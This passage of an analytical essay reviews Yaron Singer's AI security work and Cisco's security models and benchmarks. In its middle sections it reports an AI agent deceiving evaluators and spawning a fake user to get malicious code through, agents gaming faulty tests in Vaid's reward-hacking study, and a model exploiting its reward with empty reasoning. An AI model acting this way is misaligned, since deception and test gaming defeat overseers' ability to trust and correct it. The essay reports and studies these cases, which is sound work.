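The second piece of advice, to decide what the model is for and reduce it to that "very minimal task", partly makes up for this. A retailer's chatbot that can look up only the status of the customer's own order can't reveal anyone's medical records, whatever the prompt. The restriction works even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Security engineers have followed the same rule, called least privilege, for decades. It is probably Singer's best advice. Its only drawback is that it makes the model less useful, but that can matter a lot, since a personal agent that can use only one of its owner's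 accounts can't do much for them.

More broadly, Singer expressed "grave concerns" about people who rely on AI for critical decisions in health care, finance and national security without realizing its limitations. He had told Practical AI that having a person check each decision "doesn't scale". More software, such as a firewall, must then do the checking, and customers can trust that software too much as well.

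Companies also want to customize models with their own data, which Singer described to Harvard Magazine as a dilemma. The data may give a company an advantage over its competitors, but the model may leak them. Warner reports another danger, found through tests at a Fortune 100 company that was the first paying customer for the generative product from Singer's company. According to Warner, who gives no figures, companies often "fine-tune" existing models by training them further on their own examples, which exposes the models to new security risks.

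Singer's team also advised on The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and Singer says the team found that anyone could extract complete articles from models like ChatGPT. If so, people can also extract a hospital's records from a model trained on them. A company can avoid some of this risk by keeping confidential data in a separate database and letting the model retrieve only what the current user has permission to see.

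### Reducing risk or eliminating it

Singer told Calcalist that the company's mission was to "reduce" the risks of AI. By August 2023 Singer was saying "eliminate", and stressed that the mission was not to "mitigate" or "reduce" them. The interviewer compared this to aiming for a world where nobody ever gets sick. Singer agreed, and hoped to still be working on the same problem in five years. In 2025 Singer told Harvard Magazine that nobody could ever fully resolve AI's vulnerabilities, because new attacks would keep appearing and people would forget to update software or misconfigure cloud services. Singer said society would accept some of the risk, as it does with other technologies.

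These statements are compatible if "eliminate" is read as an aspiration, which is how Singer explained it. But the later view fits his definition of risk much better. If risk is likelihood and impact, a company should keep reducing it as long as the reduction is worth more than it costs, and can reach zero only by not using the model. A customer who took the mission statement literally would be making the mistake of overtrust that Singer warns about.

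### "Very limited"

Asked on *What's Your Problem* what people worry about too much, Singer named job losses and killer robots. Singer's reason was that AI is "very limited" and in no way a replacement for human intelligence, though Singer thought this view might come from studying AI's vulnerabilities. Singer also said that professors who understand AI from the inside share this attitude and the same fears, and named Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

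Hinton had spent the previous three months saying nearly the opposite. In May 2023 he left Google and said that AI systems were very close to human intelligence and would become "much more intelligent than us", as Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported. He once thought this would take up to 50 years, but now estimated 5 to 20. Later that month he signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In June he gave a talk on six dangers of AI. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* lists unemployment, "battle robots" and existential risk among them, so the talk covered everything Singer was less worried about.

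Singer and Hinton both worried about bias, which Singer's company tested for. But Hinton feared that a strong technology would get out of control, whereas Singer feared that people would put too much trust in a weak one. On catastrophic risk, Singer's view was closer to that of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton but rejected the idea that machines will dominate humans just because they are smarter.

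The gap between Singer's 2023 position and Hinton's has since widened. In November 2026, Hinton told a Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The two men do agree about testing. In an October interview, Hinton said that AI development won't stop and that people shouldn't refuse to use AI because of its risks (summarized in Chinese in Huxiu, 2026, *Hinton最新访谈*). He wants developers to prove to independent reviewers that their systems are safe before release, as drug companies must. That is a stricter version of the third-party testing that Singer predicted in 2022.

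"Very limited" was the wrong guide to what generative AI could become, though it was a defensible description of the chatbots of 2023, which often invented facts and failed at simple arithmetic. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several checking programs.

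The Riemann proof doesn't affect Singer's impossibility theorems, because they concern optimizing from limited or faulty data, not finding proofs. For the same reason, the theorems never supported a general claim that AI is limited. The proof doesn't settle what will happen to jobs or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but it undermines the reason Singer gave for worrying less about both.

It also supports Singer's case for separate testing. Mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude, because a separate proof checker could verify its work. This is possible because mathematics has an exact standard for a valid step. Diagnoses and loan decisions have no comparable standard, so the warning about overtrust still applies to models far more capable than those of 2023.

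### Failures without an attacker

Security teams look for attackers or bad data, but a model can fail without either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot, which nobody had tampered with, gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

Agents can fail in more elaborate ways. Field reports an example from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human ratings, who said in Toronto that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete its assigned challenge. When people got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. In this account, the agent used deception to pursue its task, and no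 intruder was involved.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a simpler kind of cheating in 17 experiments. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to write code specially to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. With one OpenAI model, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Testing the agents one at a time before release would have given little warning of this increase.

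Most of the experiments started with a cheat that Vaid had planted, but cheating also arose without one. In teams with no earlier work to look at, a third of the agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without it. The sentence was true and harmless, and contained nothing that a filter for bad input should block.

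Singer could reply with the argument from 2022. If the root cause doesn't matter, a guard can check what an agent does without knowing why. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that did this approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. The rejected code had stayed where other agents could read it. For them it was bad data, which a firewall is supposed to remove. Vaid leaves to future research whether removing it would stop the spread.

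Vaid's recommendations would also suit a company like Singer's. They include accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and getting warnings from honest agents to the team early. After such a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one the system had already accepted.

This reply covers only failures that a guard can recognize. Vaid's reviewer could catch the cheats easily because they were visible in short programs. An agent that lies to a stranger about its purpose is harder to catch, since the guard would have to know the truth. How often agents cheat in ordinary work is also unknown. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

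The reply also leaves out what a model's builders can do. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. The difference between the companies' models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But if training can make a model report a faulty test instead of cheating, some of the best protection has to come from the people who build the model, and Singer's principle of decoupling would make someone else responsible for it.

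## Singer's work and arguments at Cisco

At Cisco, a large American maker of network equipment, Singer's group kept testing and guarding other companies' models but also began building its own to help defend ordinary computer systems. Singer argues that general-purpose language models do this work poorly.

### The acquisition

Cisco announced on August 26, 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, and had completed the deal by September 24, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). The announcement gives no price, but Warner puts it at $400 million and says Singer had three other offers. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reported that Cisco had invested in the company a couple of years earlier.

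Singer sold to Cisco because he thought language models were spreading faster than a startup could grow. He told Warner that "Cisco runs the internet" and that nothing could have a bigger impact than a firewall protecting every AI application that runs through it. That overstates Cisco's position. Cisco mostly sells equipment to the organizations that run networks, and a router that forwards an encrypted message can't read the prompt inside it. Cisco itself claimed only that putting the technology into its security and networking products would let it see all of a customer's AI traffic. Still, it's much easier to sell a firewall to companies that already buy their network security from the same firm.

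In early 2025 Cisco launched AI Defense. That April, Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, wrote that the product shows a company where its staff use AI, continually validates the models and enforces guardrails. The last two functions correspond to the stress test and the AI firewall that Robust Intelligence had sold.

### The case for specialized models

The acquisition announcement promised both "security for AI and AI for security". Security for AI means protecting a model, for example by blocking a prompt that would make a chatbot reveal customer records. AI for security means using a model to defend other systems, for example by having it read a night's alarms and pick out the few that look like a break-in. Robust Intelligence had sold security for AI. In April 2025 Cisco launched Foundation AI, a team led by Singer that works largely on AI for security. According to Cisco, the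 team's founders came from Robust Intelligence.

Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025) reports Singer's argument that language models had changed cybersecurity far less than they had changed programming, mainly because standard models are not built for security and its very specific language. Closed models, which customers can use only through the provider, are also difficult or impossible to adapt. Singer's remedy was a small, specialized model that anyone could download and train further, since even a specialized model won't cover everything a particular organization needs.

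*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025), which Singer co-wrote about the team's first model, provides some evidence for the point about language. It examines the filters that developers use to clean web text for training. Security writing is full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so a filter meant to keep good English would discard useful material, including descriptions of known software vulnerabilities. A general model may therefore learn less about security than it could from the web, though a much larger one may still learn enough.

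The argument also combines two claims that need separate evidence, because a specialized model can be closed and an open model can be general.

### Foundation-Sec-8B

The team's first model, Foundation-Sec-8B, has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. To train it, Kassianik and colleagues collected about 4 tebibytes of raw web data, starting from cybersecurity sites. Their first filter searched for any of about 800 security terms and let through too much irrelevant text. They then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite label documents as relevant or not, and used 26,000 of the labeled documents to train a small classifier that worked better. After filtering and removing duplicates, about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) remained, or about 0.6 percent of the original data by size.

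Kassianik and colleagues built Foundation-Sec-8B by further training Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, on cybersecurity data. Meta had already trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many as the cybersecurity data contained. Techzine wrote that Foundation-Sec-8B was trained exclusively on cybersecurity data, but that describes only the last stage.

They then compared it with other models on four tests. One, from a collection called CTIBench, asks multiple-choice questions about threats. Another CTIBench test gives the model a record of a vulnerability and asks for the underlying type of weakness. If the record describes a website that lets visitors slip commands into its database, for instance, the answer is SQL injection. CyberMetric and SecBench test general security knowledge. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

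| Model | CTIBench, multiple choice | CTIBench, weakness type | CyberMetric | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 66.2 | 72.0 | 84.8 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (its parent) | 62.3 | 63.0 | 84.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8 | 70.9 | 91.8 | 83.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0 | 65.9 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| SecGemini | 86.3 | 86.1 | not reported | not reported |

Comparing Foundation-Sec-8B with its parent model is the best way to measure what the extra training did. The training added 9 points on naming the weakness and 4 on the questions about threats, but nothing on CyberMetric, and the SecBench score fell slightly. Foundation-Sec-8B did about as well on the weakness test as a general model nearly nine times its size, but the larger model was far ahead on the two tests of broader knowledge.

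The SecGemini row supports only half of Singer's argument. SecGemini, Google's specialized security model, did much better than everything else on both tests for which Google reported results. But it's closed, and it builds on a general-purpose Google model with live access to threat intelligence.

Foundation-Sec-8B is also less open than the term "open source" suggests. Anyone can download, run and modify it, which meets Singer's demand for a model that customers can adapt. But its training data is proprietary, according to the later *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), so users can't check what the model learned from.

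### The reasoning model and the tools of January 2026

Foundation-Sec-8B was a base model, which only continues a text, though Singer and Patel described it at its 2025 launch as a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A chat version followed in August. It beat GPT-4o-mini at naming the type of a security weakness, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025). An updated version now runs a feature of Identity Intelligence, a product that protects user accounts. Cisco calls this its first customer feature to run entirely on a model it built.

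The reasoning model came in January 2026, and Singer was again a co-author of the report. Yang and colleagues first trained the model on about two million worked examples, which they generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed general model of the kind they considered inadequate for security. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered each question five times and a program rewarded the correct answers.

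The model learned to exploit this by giving correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning, such as the single word "No" for every prompt. The researchers added a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. The penalty makes the reasoning look right but doesn't test whether it led to the answer, which matters because Yang and colleagues want analysts to be able to audit the model's logic. Singer's warning that testers discover only what they test for also applies here.

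On ten security benchmarks, the reasoning model beat Meta's general chat model of the same size and family on eight. It had the best score of any model tested at naming the weakness type, with 75.3 percent against 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5. But GPT-5 beat it on eight of the ten benchmarks, often by a wide margin, and Qwen-3-8B, a general open model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat it on five. Singer's model led Qwen by 70 percent to 46 on a test made from recent vulnerabilities but trailed it by 73 to 84 on SecBench. These results make a good case for specialized training on particular tasks, but they don't show that general models serve security work poorly as a whole.

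Cisco released two other tools with the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco Foundation AI debuts agentic security tools to protect autonomous AI systems* (2026). One is a search system that changes its queries as it finds new evidence. The other, PEAK, is for threat hunting, the search for intruders who haven't set off any alarm. Its agents study a type of attacker and the company's data, then write a plan for human analysts, who keep control. Singer once said that having a person check every decision "doesn't scale", but one plan for a hunt is much easier to review than thousands of automated decisions.

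SiliconANGLE quoted Singer as vice president of AI and security at Cisco Foundation AI on January 29, 2026, the most recent dated confirmation that Singer held the post. Singer was not an author of the later Cisco work described below, so it tests Singer's argument but may not reflect Singer's views.

### Small models against GPT-5.5

In July 2026 Cisco released Antares, a family of small models that look for vulnerable files in a program's code repository. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained general models from IBM on security reasoning and code search, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for finding the right files.

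Cisco's team also built the benchmark, which has 500 tasks from 290 real repositories. The model gets a general description of one type of weakness and may run 15 commands to search and read files before naming the vulnerable ones. The score, called F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the named files that are vulnerable, with recall $R$, the share of the vulnerable files that the model named:

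$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a vulnerability spans two files and a model lists three files, only one of which is correct, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 score is 0.4. A model that lists no correct files scores 0.

GPT-5.5 averaged 0.229 over all tasks at its highest reasoning setting and 0.221 at its default. Antares-3B, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 0.223, and the 1-billion version averaged 0.209. GLM-5.2, the best of the large open general models, has 753 billion parameters and averaged 0.186. Antares took about 15 minutes to run the whole benchmark and cost less than a dollar. GPT-5.5 took roughly five hours and cost more than $100, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026).

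The difference in cost matters because each run looks for only one type of weakness. At these prices, checking one repository for all 147 types in the benchmark would cost about $29 with GPT-5.5 and 29 cents with Antares, and a company may want to repeat the check whenever its code changes. DJ Sampath, a senior vice president at Cisco, told Axios in effect that a small job doesn't need an expensive tool. Antares can also run on the company's own machines, so secret code never has to leave them.

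So Antares supports the case for specialized models, but mainly on cost and privacy. On accuracy, the small models caught up with a large general one without clearly passing it, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Results also varied with repository size. In repositories under 100 kilobytes, Antares-1B scored 0.843 and beat every general model. In those over 10 megabytes, which account for 223 of the 500 tasks, GPT-5.5 outperformed Antares. Searching for suspicious terms works well when the model can look at most of the files, but a large program may require understanding how its parts fit together.

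Specializing a model in a similar task is also not enough. CodeScout-14B, a model trained to find the code behind ordinary software problems, scored only 0.044. Antares did well after training on almost exactly the benchmark's task, with the same kinds of commands and a similar limit on how many it could use, while GPT-5.5 had no such preparation.

All these scores are low in absolute terms. Antares-3B found 22 percent of the vulnerable files on average, so a clean result is weak evidence that a program is safe. Vijay and colleagues also did not measure false alarms on code without vulnerabilities, since every task they ran contained one. Antares-1B named at least one file in 99.4 percent of tasks. If it does the same with safe code, it will raise a false alarm nearly every time, and a human will have to check each one. Cisco presents the output as a list for experts to review and expects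 companies to keep their other security tools.

Cisco has also retreated from openness. In 2025 Singer said that everything Foundation AI built would eventually be available to the community. But when Cisco launched Antares, it offered the two smaller models only to defenders it had verified and kept the strongest for its own products. Axios reports that the vetting is meant to keep the tools away from criminals. That is a reasonable precaution, but the same concern is a reason to keep general models closed, and it shows that a useful security model may be hard to open fully.

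### Cisco's use of general models

Cisco has turned to a closed, general-purpose model for work close to Singer's original business. On November 9, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that AI Defense would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to test customers' AI systems by attacking them. Chang was one of Singer's co-authors on the Foundation-Sec-8B report.

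The customer describes in plain language what to test for. The software then studies the target, invents attacks, and changes them based on the target's answers. Mythos helps plan the tests and write the attacks. Customers may test only systems they have permission to test, a named person is responsible for each test, and the software keeps a record.

This counts against the view that security needs specialized models, at least for inventing new attacks on unfamiliar systems. The evidence reflects Cisco's judgment, though, and a measured comparison with a specialized attacker would be stronger. The arrangement also shows that a company can adapt a closed model to security work by building specialized software around it rather than retraining it.

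Two weeks later, Cisco (2026) and OpenAI launched Shirudo, an open-source project that helps protect running Linux computers until their owners can install a permanent fix. The openness Singer wanted is in the software, while OpenAI is a leading maker of closed general models. The partnership alone is little evidence of which kind of model is better at the job.

On December 2, *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) introduced a benchmark for a broader comparison of models. Its 1,294 security challenges require agents to break into systems, investigate intrusions and repair vulnerable code. None of the 28 models tested was best at every family of tasks, so a security team may do better with several models than with one.

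Ten of the models have no results for attacks, eight of them because their providers refused such tasks or don't serve them. These refusals partly support Kassianik and colleagues, who complained in 2025 that commercial providers' restrictions hinder security professionals. Someone who has to attack a system to test it may need a different model. But the ten models have seven of the eight best scores for defense. The restricted models are therefore among the best available for investigating intrusions, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that they serve security poorly.

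One of the professors Cisco quotes praising Sec-ACE says that benchmarks should be independent of model developers and that Cisco is uniquely placed to maintain them. But Foundation AI develops security models itself. The strictest version of Singer's own principle of independent testing would require someone else to run the benchmark on Cisco's models.
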